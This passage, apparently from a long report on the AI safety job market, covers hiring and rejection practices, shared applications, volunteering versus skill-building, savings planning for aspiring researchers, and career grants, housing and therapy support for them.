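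GiveWell has hired dedicated recruiters to speed up its process, and Richards reported in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* that it now rarely takes more than a week to reply at any stage. It also explained each stage in advance, wrote to candidates in a warmer tone and told them plainly not to expect feedback. In about 18 months, it had received only two or three negative interview reviews on the employer review site Glassdoor, or roughly 10 percent of the total. Negative reviews had been much more common before that. The reviews don't show which change helped most, because they were voluntary and GiveWell made all the changes at around the same time.

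Employers that hire slowly can still publish their timetables. Zealley found that telling candidates the timetable near the start often made a long process easier to bear. The MATS fellow asked programmes to allow two weekends for second-stage applications, because several fellowships tend to set deadlines on the same weekend. These clashes are hardest on people with full-time jobs.

Some of Michaels's interviewees wanted employers to stop accepting applications after the first 100. This would limit the number of rejections and the reviewers' workload, but it would favour people who can check job boards every day.

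These changes don't help candidates if the organisation cuts the job. Anaeli V. twice went through a full selection process, once with a work trial and once with a final interview with the chief operating officer, then learned that the organisation had changed its plans and cut the job. Anaeli V. suggested that someone outside the organisation could check whether it needs and can fund a post before it advertises.

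### Feedback after a rejection

Feedback could spare rejected applicants from repeating the same mistake for a year, but it is hard to provide at scale. If a useful comment takes 15 minutes to write, feedback for 30 late-stage candidates takes seven and a half hours of staff time, while feedback for 2,000 applicants takes 500. It therefore makes sense to start with people who have done a long test or interview, because there are fewer of them and they have given up the most time.

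Employers also worry about the law. In a reply to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a commenter with experience of large hiring rounds warned that in some countries feedback to a candidate could suggest unlawful discrimination. The commenter had seen employers avoid this by describing what strong and weak candidates did in general, rather than commenting on individuals. An employer might say, for example, that strong candidates identified the main risks in a scenario and put them in a sensible order, while weaker ones missed most of them. Candidates could then judge their own answers against that description.

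Applicants can't always tell from general feedback why they were rejected. When XLab listed its usual reasons for early rejections, Ávila reread the saved answers and couldn't see how any of the reasons applied. XLab offered a few sentences of individual feedback by email, but Ávila hesitated to give up anonymity. Another applicant said Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity, gave far better feedback than any other employer.

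MATS gave one applicant who reached its third stage long comments on their work test, along with resources for their particular project. It generated much of this material with language models, which make detailed feedback less work to produce. Someone still needs to check that the feedback is right, because an applicant may spend months acting on it.

Programmes also need to communicate decisions accurately. The Center for Human-Compatible AI accidentally invited everyone to its second stage, then rejected many of them an hour later and again a week after that, according to yeedrag. MARS, another research programme, sent a rejection email that revealed the other recipients. SPAR told yeedrag they had been rejected from every project, and changed its decision only after two mentors asked why yeedrag wasn't joining them.

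### Letters for people who nearly got in

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek suggests that programmes could tell applicants when they met the standard and were rejected only for lack of places. Some programmes already do. Lateral Workshop sends its best rejected applicants a different letter from the one other rejected applicants receive. Horizon's career accelerator goes further and offers its best rejected applicants a paid trip to a workshop in Washington, $400 towards help with applications and a place on lists it shares with employers.

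Żurek also suggests that rejection emails list similar programmes with open applications. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter. It directs people who chose the wrong subject to a more suitable one and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Setting this up takes work, but afterwards a reviewer only has to choose the right version. Other organisations' suggestions are often less useful. Almost half of the letters in the 2026 collection recommended BlueDot, which most experienced applicants already know.

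*AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* (September 2026) provides two free templates, which its author planned to use at the Lisbon AI Safety Hub. One is for near misses and the other is for "long-shots", people who need to learn much more. The near-miss letter tells people that they were among the strongest applicants and invites them to a hackathon. But the long-shot letter also attributes the rejection to "many more strong applicants than places" and tells people not to read too much into it. This is kind, but a weak applicant could easily conclude that they had almost succeeded.

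The MATS fellow saw the same problem in rejection letters where programmes claimed to be "impressed by your profile". The fellow wanted programmes to back up such praise by giving promising people a reference that named their strengths, their weaknesses and the reason for the rejection. A programme that wouldn't sign such a reference should leave out the compliment.

Honest encouragement can also make a search more harmful by making it harder to stop, as near misses did for Prometheus. Someone with three months of savings may need to know both that they met the standard and how many people who met it got in the following year. Nobody seems to have followed the recipients of different letters to see who reapplied, who found a place and who ran out of money.

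### Passing applicants on

Żurek proposes that applicants who almost got into one programme go straight to the second round of another. This would save them from filling in another form and save the next programme a first-round review. It might also fill some of the places that programmes leave empty. If a programme would fill every place anyway, each person who gets in this way displaces someone else.

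Astra and MATS already let applicants reuse references and coding-test scores across the two programmes. Fully handing applicants over to another programme requires more trust. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* questions whether programmes would accept each other's judgement, or have time to decide where each person belongs. Applicants also tailor their answers to one programme, which can hide what else they might be good at. The MATS fellow thought only the biggest fellowships could make such recommendations normal.

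Many application forms already ask for permission to share the applicant's details with other organisations. Anaeli V. always ticked the box and never heard from another organisation as a result, though a commenter on the rejection-letter post had been invited to apply for jobs that way. Abraham Rowe of Good Structures, which runs hiring rounds for other organisations, gets three to five requests a month for candidates and usually passes on finalists who have agreed to this. Sharing details therefore helps some people, but applicants can't see it happening.

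Ávila was willing to share a CV for up to a year, but not test results, in case one bad day affected every later application. 80,000 Hours' head of recruiting liked the idea of telling applicants exactly what the box covers and added it to a list of things to consider.

### Shared databases and joint hiring rounds

*Gaps and opportunities in the EA talent and recruiting landscape* (Anya Hunt and Katie Glass, 2022) suggested a single opt-in database for employers and job seekers. The same year, a plan for a common application nearly won support from a major funder before its prospective founder withdrew for personal reasons. In 2024 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was discussing a short form that several AI safety programmes could use for their first round. Anaeli V. knew of no shared system of this kind that had been built by February 2026.

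Rowe had looked into the idea of a common application most thoroughly and explained the result in reply to Anaeli V. About 20 organisations said they would use one, at least for operations jobs. Rowe estimated that the system, including some vetting of candidates, would save employers 500 to 1,350 hours a year in total but take even more hours to run. Employers would still want to do their own advertising, and an easier application would attract more people to screen.

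That calculation leaves out the applicants' time. Anaeli V. estimated that if five organisations each receive 300 applications that take half an hour, applicants spend 750 hours on first forms alone. If the same 300 people applied to all five, one shared form would save them 600 hours. Four such quarters would save 2,400 hours a year, more than Rowe's highest estimate for employers. The overlap would be smaller in practice, but a funder might reach a different conclusion if it counted applicants' time as well as employers'.

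*Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA*, also from 2026, goes further and proposes joint hiring rounds. Several organisations would share one selection process and accept exactly as many people as they had jobs, so everyone selected would get one. A language model supervised by a human panel would match people to jobs. The author, a concert pianist and recruiter who is trying to change careers, guesses that separate hiring improves the fit between person and organisation only from about 90 to 95 percent. But Coefficient Giving, Good Structures and the careers service High Impact Professionals had discussed a common process and concluded that it would be extremely hard to do well, even for operations jobs.

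Joint selection would also make mistakes harder for candidates to recover from. Suppose each employer screens out a good candidate 20 percent of the time. The chance that five employers all reject that candidate is about 0.03 percent (0.2^5) if they judge independently, but 20 percent if they share one screen. The difference would be smaller in practice because employers' judgements already overlap, but a shared system would still need to let people appeal or try again soon.

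One reader of Ávila's post suggested a trial in which programmes would use a short common form alongside their usual ones for a single round, and pay applicants for the extra work. The programmes could then check whether the common form would have screened out anyone they eventually accepted. Another reader asked whether sharing a form might break competition law, but many American universities already share one.

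In a more modest version already under way, High Impact Professionals is adding a marker to profiles in its talent directory to show when someone was a top candidate for a job. This gives people who keep finishing second evidence that they were strong candidates, and it doesn't require employers to change how they hire.

### Paid contracts in place of volunteering

Volunteering favours people who can afford to work for nothing. Aiken suggested that organisations turn some of their generalist work into short paid projects, such as writing a communications strategy, improving recruitment or reviewing legal templates. The worker would earn some money and have something to show the next employer, while the organisation would get useful work and see how the person performs. Marais was considering a service to connect freelancers with AI safety organisations.

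Anaeli V. had seen organisations hire a consultant for a few months while they searched for a permanent employee. Denis wanted them to go further and give a "reasonably good" applicant a three-month trial instead of spending three months on selection, much as people hire a competent plumber without looking for the best one. This would shorten the search but move much of the risk to the new employee, who might leave a secure job and be unemployed three months later. Part-time contracts would be safer for people who already have work.

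The main obstacle is supervision. Richards explained that at GiveWell, volunteers and contractors need a lot of training and management for what they produce, and outsiders seldom know what the organisation most needs. An AI safety organisation with no one free to train a junior employee would have the same trouble with a contractor. Short contracts are most practical for work that doesn't require knowing the organisation well, such as rebuilding a website, which Marais had done as a volunteer.

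## Advice, money and support for applicants

As long as few organisations pay for short projects, applicants must decide whether to do them unpaid. The career changer who spent about seven months mainly on applications concluded that applicants should, and in November 2025 urged others who had been rejected to stop applying and get to work. Two months earlier, an EA Forum writer who had also been rejected many times had instead recommended building skills in ordinary jobs for about five years and then coming back. Which advice makes sense depends on a person's savings, skills and timelines.

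### Offering useful work directly

Under the November advice, applicants first choose the danger they most want to reduce and the one to three most promising ways to reduce it. They then find out who already does this work and write to them with a specific offer of free help. If nobody is doing the work well, they consider starting their own project. The career changer recommended getting straight to the point, since most recipients are busy, and offering to fix a real problem, such as mistakes on an organisation's website.

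The reasoning is that constant applying teaches people to look competent rather than be competent, which seems a poor use of time to someone with short timelines. The career changer also assumed that an organisation would rather hire or fund a good volunteer than a stranger. This does happen. One person who volunteered for an information website about AI safety went on to other opportunities and now works at Redwood Research. Another volunteer was so competent that the head of the group behind AISafety.com handed the organisation over to him. But both examples are success stories, and nobody knows how often volunteering leads to a job.

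The career changer meant this advice for people with a financial safety net. They also had support from the EA Hotel, which houses people cheaply or for free. One reader without a safety net thought that only people who quit their jobs needed one. The reader had organised mentoring programmes and led an AI Safety Camp project part-time, and still applied for suitable jobs in the hope of working on safety 40 hours a week.

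When someone objected that many people can't afford to work for free, the career changer replied that writing applications is unpaid too, so they might as well spend that time volunteering. Someone who moves 300 hours from applications to volunteering indeed loses no income, but resigning to volunteer full-time for six months means losing half a year's salary.

Choosing a problem can also take a long time. The career changer read for about two months before settling on an international treaty. One commenter always got stuck at this step because the subject was overwhelming. Another, who had also spent a long time on it, suggested listing five options and rolling dice to choose.

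Policy work is harder to start this way. A commenter pointed out that lobbying takes contacts, skills and credentials, and that people who don't know what they are doing can cause harm. The career changer answered that newcomers could stick to small, low-risk offers of help and ask for criticism. Small tasks such as correcting a policy organisation's website avoid the harm but are unlikely to qualify anyone to advise a government.

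Some technical beginners face a similar problem. A machine learning course rejected one applicant partly because they had little public code, and suggested they publish some safety projects. The applicant had wanted to take the course to learn how to do such projects.

A reader proposed that organisations link to the advice in their rejection letters. Another was uneasy because an applicant could read it as "we won't pay you, so do it for free". The first reader agreed that the objection was reasonable and drafted a letter that admitted the lack of money and addressed only people who could support themselves. Even with that wording, an employer that benefits from free work has an interest in recommending it.

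Applying can itself be useful. One commenter became a better writer through work tests and learned what different organisations do, though only because they got past the first round. Another suggested that aspiring researchers email possible mentors directly, since one good match is enough. Someone who had tried this for a few months thought it was going well but wanted to see whether they could publish their paper before recommending the approach.

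Direct offers therefore suit people who can do useful work, such as designing websites or writing software, without much supervision, and who have savings or free evenings. They are much riskier for a beginner who would have to quit a job first.

### What one employer wanted in 2023

A finished project can help an applicant more than another application, and advice given in 2023 by a founder of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, helps to explain why. The founder applied for several safety jobs in 2022 while working on a doctorate in machine learning. Having heard that the field needed researchers, the founder expected to find a job easily, but learned that there were far more good applicants than openings.

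The founder later interviewed perhaps 70 to 100 people in less than a year and came to think that hiring mostly worked, because a well-chosen question soon showed the limits of a candidate's knowledge and few people could pass for a good engineer for an hour without being one. The founder had also often known the person who got a job they had both applied for, and each time thought that person had been the better choice.

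The founder therefore advised applicants to get good at the main skill a job requires and then prove it with a similar project. The founder compared two imaginary candidates with similar educations and equally good ideas, one of whom had also finished a three-month interpretability project and published the code. An employer could judge that candidate's skill, motivation and ability to finish things, whereas the other had only described what they might do. The founder thought proving skill this way mattered more than practising coding puzzles or building a large network.

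The founder may have too much confidence in hiring. People who succeed have some reason to think the process was fair, and MATS's application data only weakly predicted how mentors later rated its fellows. The founder also suggested that applicants treat a rejection without an interview as a sign that they clearly weren't ready and should build skills for about six months. A MATS mentor who had screened many CVs disagreed, having found them very unreliable and skewed towards people with familiar credentials. The mentor found a ten-hour work task far more informative, and often accepted people who looked mediocre on paper.

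Six months of study may also produce nothing that shows on a CV. The mentor recommended that applicants first ask a friend, ideally one with hiring experience, to read a recent application. If the problem is a badly described project, an evening of rewriting could fix it.

The founder's advice to do a project through MATS or a similar programme has become harder to follow, because MATS now rejects the vast majority of its applicants. Someone who needs a mentor for their first project may have to get through the same competition that the project was supposed to help them with.

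### Building skills elsewhere

The EA Forum writer considered 30 rejections very weak evidence that someone could not do good with their career. They advised taking ordinary jobs that build useful skills, while volunteering, writing and keeping in touch with people in the movement. They gave the example of a communications specialist who couldn't find an EA job, worked elsewhere for three or four years and is now communications lead at the School for Moral Ambition. Another example was a man with a doctorate in evolutionary psychology who retrained in data science and spent three years as an AI consultant. He then met his future boss at a conference and became a researcher on alternatives to animal products.

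Both examples are successes the writer chose, and neither person went into AI safety. The writer also claimed that a job search typically takes 100 to 200 applications. One commenter called these numbers crazy and recommended fewer, better applications for jobs the person had a real chance of getting.

The advice is less useful to people who already have experience. A commenter with more than nine years of work experience felt that discussions of rejection focused on young people. Recent graduates can leave and return with more skills, but this commenter already had those skills and suspected that employers preferred people who had spent their student years in EA. Taking a high-paying job to donate isn't easy for everyone either. The commenter gave the example of a charity fundraiser who would have to switch to a corporate career after 14 years. Another critic found it galling that a movement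 could encourage people to commit to a field and later tell them to work elsewhere and donate.

The most serious objection to a five-year plan is that transformative AI may arrive before the plan is complete. The writer replied that even people who expect AI to advance quickly are uncertain, and quoted Todd, who put the chance of transformative AI by about 2030 at roughly 50 percent, though the estimate varied between 30 and 80 percent depending on the day. If progress slows, the field will still need experienced people after 2030.

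A hypothetical example shows how much that estimate matters. Suppose continuing to apply gives someone a 20 percent chance of getting a safety job in time to be useful. Spending five years building skills would raise the chance to 50 percent, but only if there is still useful work to do then.

| Chance that five years is soon enough | Overall chance if they build skills first | Overall chance if they keep applying |
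|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |

On these numbers, building skills is the better choice if the chance of having enough time is above 40 percent. Todd's estimates imply a chance of 20 to 70 percent, so they could support either option. The rapid AI progress of 2026 makes a five-year plan less attractive than it was when the writer proposed it. A two-year plan would be less likely to run out of time.

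However, the person building skills earns a salary whatever happens and can keep sending a few applications. This option suits anyone who has dependants or little saved, even if their timelines are fairly short. It also suits people who most want to work at one of a few famous organisations, since another commenter guessed that more than 95 percent of highly useful jobs were outside explicitly EA organisations.

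### How long to try

People who want to take a break from paid work can limit the damage by deciding in advance when to stop. In the discussion of the November advice, one commenter recommended having enough savings to last at least six months longer than the planned break, and preferably a year longer. The commenter thought people should have enough money that they don't constantly feel short of it, and warned that AI might have changed the job market by the time they needed to return to paid work.

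The same commenter later suggested having at least three years of savings before quitting, to cover two years of safety work and one of finding another source of money. They advised people with less saved to keep a well-paid job and do projects in the evenings, and new graduates to spend at least six months working for a boss first. Another participant thought most people could find four to eight hours a week alongside a job.

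Maya, a hypothetical aspiring researcher, has a young son and a job that pays $3,500 a month after tax. She spends $3,000 a month, including $1,300 on rent, and has saved $36,000. Her savings would cover twelve months of spending, but she may not be able to afford a year off work.

| Reserve | Money kept for the reserve | Longest break she could take |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 12 months |
| Six months | $18,000 | 6 months |
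| One year | $36,000 | None |

Maya should end her break when her savings fall to $18,000, her six-month reserve, even if an application is still open. She would then live on the reserve while looking for ordinary work. A limit based on her bank balance is safer than a date alone, because a $6,000 repair bill would shorten the break from six months to four instead of reducing the reserve.

Near misses make it hard to stop, as Prometheus found, so Maya could show the limit to a friend before she starts. She should also decide what would justify an extension. The web developer who quit in 2017 would have accepted someone's excitement about the developer's progress as a reason to continue, but a parent should count only a paid offer or a grant.

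Maya might instead ask her employer for a four-day week. If her pay fell proportionally, to $2,800 a month, she could spend eight hours a week on safety work and would draw only $200 a month from savings. She would need two and a half years to work the 1,040 hours that a six-month break would give her.

Both options would cost $21,000 in lost pay. If she found a job at her old salary immediately after the break, her savings would be $30,000 after two and a half years either way. But the break would first reduce them to $18,000, and each month without a job after that would cost another $3,000. With the shorter week, her savings would never fall below $30,000 and she would still have a job. If her timelines are short, however, she may not want to spread six months of work over two and a half years.

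Maya also needs a fallback plan. When the Apollo founder was looking for a job, they spent 10 to 20 hours writing a plan, showed it to trusted friends and applied only to organisations they preferred to their default career. Maya could ask for unpaid leave, or choose a project that would also impress an ordinary employer. Students can fall back on their degrees, and one commenter advised them to finish if someone else was paying, since the university also gives them computing resources and professors to consult.

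A paid job can protect morale too. After several rejections, one EA Forum contributor went back to clean technology, where employers valued them, and the salary and praise reminded them that they were competent. The contributor told exhausted applicants that it was fine to apply for only two jobs a year for a while.

### Free careers advice

Several services offer free advice to people who want to work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours has advised more than 5,000 people and can introduce them to employers and experts, according to its page *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. The application takes about ten minutes, and applicants usually hear back within two weeks. Software helps with the first review and sometimes makes the decision without a person checking it.

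80,000 Hours developed the system's criteria from more than 20,000 applications and 6,000 calls. If all the calls came from those applications, about three in ten applications led to a call, though some people may have had more than one. The head of the advising team, who was once rejected by the same service, said that some rejections had taken all the momentum out of their job search.

Among people who got advice, 95 percent would recommend it to a friend and 76 percent said they had changed their plans to something with a higher impact. This shows that they valued the call, but not whether they found jobs, and the figures exclude everyone the service turned away. Those people can use an experimental AI adviser, which requires no application.

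Some other services are open to more people. Probably Good advises people at every career stage and across many causes. In *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*, it told someone who couldn't choose between it and 80,000 Hours to apply to both. Volunteers at AI Safety Quest give newcomers 30-minute calls. Each volunteer handles one to four calls a week, according to *Peer Advisor at AI Safety Quest*. *Advisors*, a list last updated in March 2026, includes all three services.

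A half-hour introduction is of little use to someone who has already completed two fellowships. They may need frank feedback on their work or a monthly check-in. Jen, who wrote the appeal to laid-off technology workers, asked in *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* whether anyone should provide regular coaching between fellowships and jobs. Successif and SteadRise, which coach people moving into the field, seemed to have limited capacity and specific entry criteria.

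Jen's own project shows how much time this takes. The appeal led to 27 requests for calls in a day, but only about 11 calls had taken place by early June 2026. Many callers needed a basic explanation of AI safety, and Jen took on two people for monthly check-ins. By July, one mid-career person had a place in a security residency and another had reached the late stages of a hiring round, but Jen had not yet reported anyone getting a job.

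Some people can't get advice or money from the usual sources. A former AI research scientist at Huawei had failed technical interviews at safety organisations and been rejected by both 80,000 Hours and the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave no feedback. By then the scientist's game company could no longer pay them, and they had a family and couldn't simply move to San Francisco or London. An adviser at Successif invited them to apply to that organisation.

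### Grants for changing careers

A grant can remove much of the financial risk of a career change. BlueDot has awarded 84 grants, averaging about $63,000 and totaling $5.3 million, for full-time moves into AI safety or biosecurity, according to its *Career Transition Grants* page. Applying takes about 45 minutes and a decision takes about two weeks, so an applicant can wait for an answer before resigning.

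Before tax, a $36,000 grant would cover a year of Maya's expenses and leave her savings untouched. But BlueDot does not allow grantees to keep a full-time or part-time job, so she couldn't combine the grant with a four-day week. She would also have to return any unspent money if she found a full-time job.

BlueDot doesn't require a background in AI safety or a course certificate, but it wants to see recent research, writing, organising or similar work. Someone who has spent a year only on applications may have little to show. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or doctorate, and it can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China.

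For people who need less money, BlueDot's Rapid Grants pay for a project or a period of exploration. According to its *Grants* page, BlueDot had made 1,359 of these grants, totaling $4.3 million. The average grant, about $3,200, would cover roughly one month of Maya's expenses. A small grant might pay for an evening project that later helps someone win a larger grant.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* supports degrees, unpaid internships and independent study, among other activities. It can also pay for a job search, as in its example of a management consultant who spends three months exploring the field and applying for jobs. People in any country can apply, and the funder aims to decide within six weeks. It prefers applicants who can't find enough money elsewhere, and it may reduce a grant if the person receives other income.

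Coefficient Giving describes four past grant recipients. Alexandra Souly left a job at Microsoft, took a master's degree and now works at Britain's AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai planned three to six months of study but got an internship that became a full-time job in biosecurity. Cai thought the move would have happened several months later without the grant. The funder presumably chose these people because they did well, so their stories don't show how often a grant leads to a job.

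In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, another source of money for individuals, announced that it would close. The fund had paid for Prometheus's year of training, and since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. That would pay for 20 grants of $50,000 each, though the new fund hopes to raise much more.

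The new fund still accepts applications from individuals and lists training for researchers among the things it supports, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, but it mainly aims to help people start organisations. Its managers argue that the field already has plenty of courses and fellowships but too few organisations that can hire. If they are right, their grants could eventually create more jobs for aspiring researchers, but someone whose savings are running out can't wait for a new organisation to grow. Some managers of the old fund plan to keep making grants part-time elsewhere, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

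| Programme | Usual amount | Main limit for an aspirant |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000, about $3,200 on average | Most grants are too small to live on for long |
| Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000, about $63,000 on average | No other job during the grant |
| Career development and transition funding | Depends on the applicant's budget | Other income may reduce the grant |
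| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | Main focus is on new projects and organisations |

None of these programmes requires a job in AI safety. They do all select applicants, so a grant application can become one more rejection.

### Cheap housing

The EA Hotel, formally known as CEEALAR, lowers people's living costs instead of giving them a salary. It charges residents between nothing and £900 a month for a room and vegan food in Blackpool, in the north of England. CEEALAR accepts people for up to six weeks at first and can extend their stay to a year. It doesn't require credentials, though residents need a project that could reduce serious risks. Some also receive money for other expenses, depending on their needs and the project's importance.

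Living with 15 to 20 people who do similar work could also help with loneliness. The arrangement mostly suits people who can move easily. Maya would still have to pay $1,300 a month for her flat, since giving it up for a six-week stay would be reckless. She would also need somewhere for her son to live.

In November 2025, the career changer whom the hotel had supported warned that the hotel couldn't afford basic maintenance and would run out of money within a few months unless it found more donors.

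### Therapy-based groups

A course called the CBT Lab offers psychological help to people who want to do a lot of good, whether or not they already have a job. It teaches cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thinking and behaviour. Participants join a small group for nine 90-minute sessions over twelve weeks and practise between sessions, for a total of four to five hours a week.

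Rethink Wellbeing, which runs the course, says it is free. Participants pay a deposit of $200, or less than $50 if they live in a poorer country or are short of money, and get it back if they attend at least eight sessions and complete the surveys. Private coaching or therapy typically costs $100 to $200 an hour. At $150, a session every two weeks would cost Maya $3,900 a year, more than a month of her runway.

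A weekly group also restores a little of the routine and company that people lose when they are out of work. But the organisation has considered offering the course to safety organisations as an employee benefit, which would not reach aspirants. Applications for the winter 2026–27 course closed on 5 October.

*Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the course with 218 people from the EA community who took it between 2023 and 2025. Several measures improved by about half a standard deviation over twelve weeks. Average scores on a 24-point depression scale fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points, depending on the year. Anxiety scores also fell each year, but only the 2025 drop was statistically significant.

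The study had no comparison group of people who didn't take the course. Many people sign up when they feel especially bad and would have felt better after three months anyway. Some of the drop may also come from the repeated-testing effect that Paul and Moser found. The course may have helped, but the results can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

Kuhlmeier and colleagues also compared three versions of the course in 2024. Fifty-seven people chose the standard version, 43 chose one with less guidance and 37 chose one based on another kind of therapy. There were no reliable differences in mental health or productivity at the end, although people on the less guided version attended only about half their sessions. Because participants chose their own version and all of them received some help, the comparison can't show whether any version was better than nothing.

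Rethink Wellbeing has sometimes claimed more than this. The title of its announcement, *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week*, implies that the course caused the gain. Its later call for applications describes a "controlled clinical trial" but states that there was no untreated control group and that the results are not causal estimates.

None of the advice services, grants or housing schemes described here seems to have had a controlled evaluation either. The CBT Lab would be one of the easiest to test. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could randomly choose who started immediately and who started three months later, then compare the two groups before the second one began. With 218 people split evenly, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The Lab should also record who was looking for work, because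 a course that helps an overworked researcher stop thinking about work in the evening may do less for someone running out of money.
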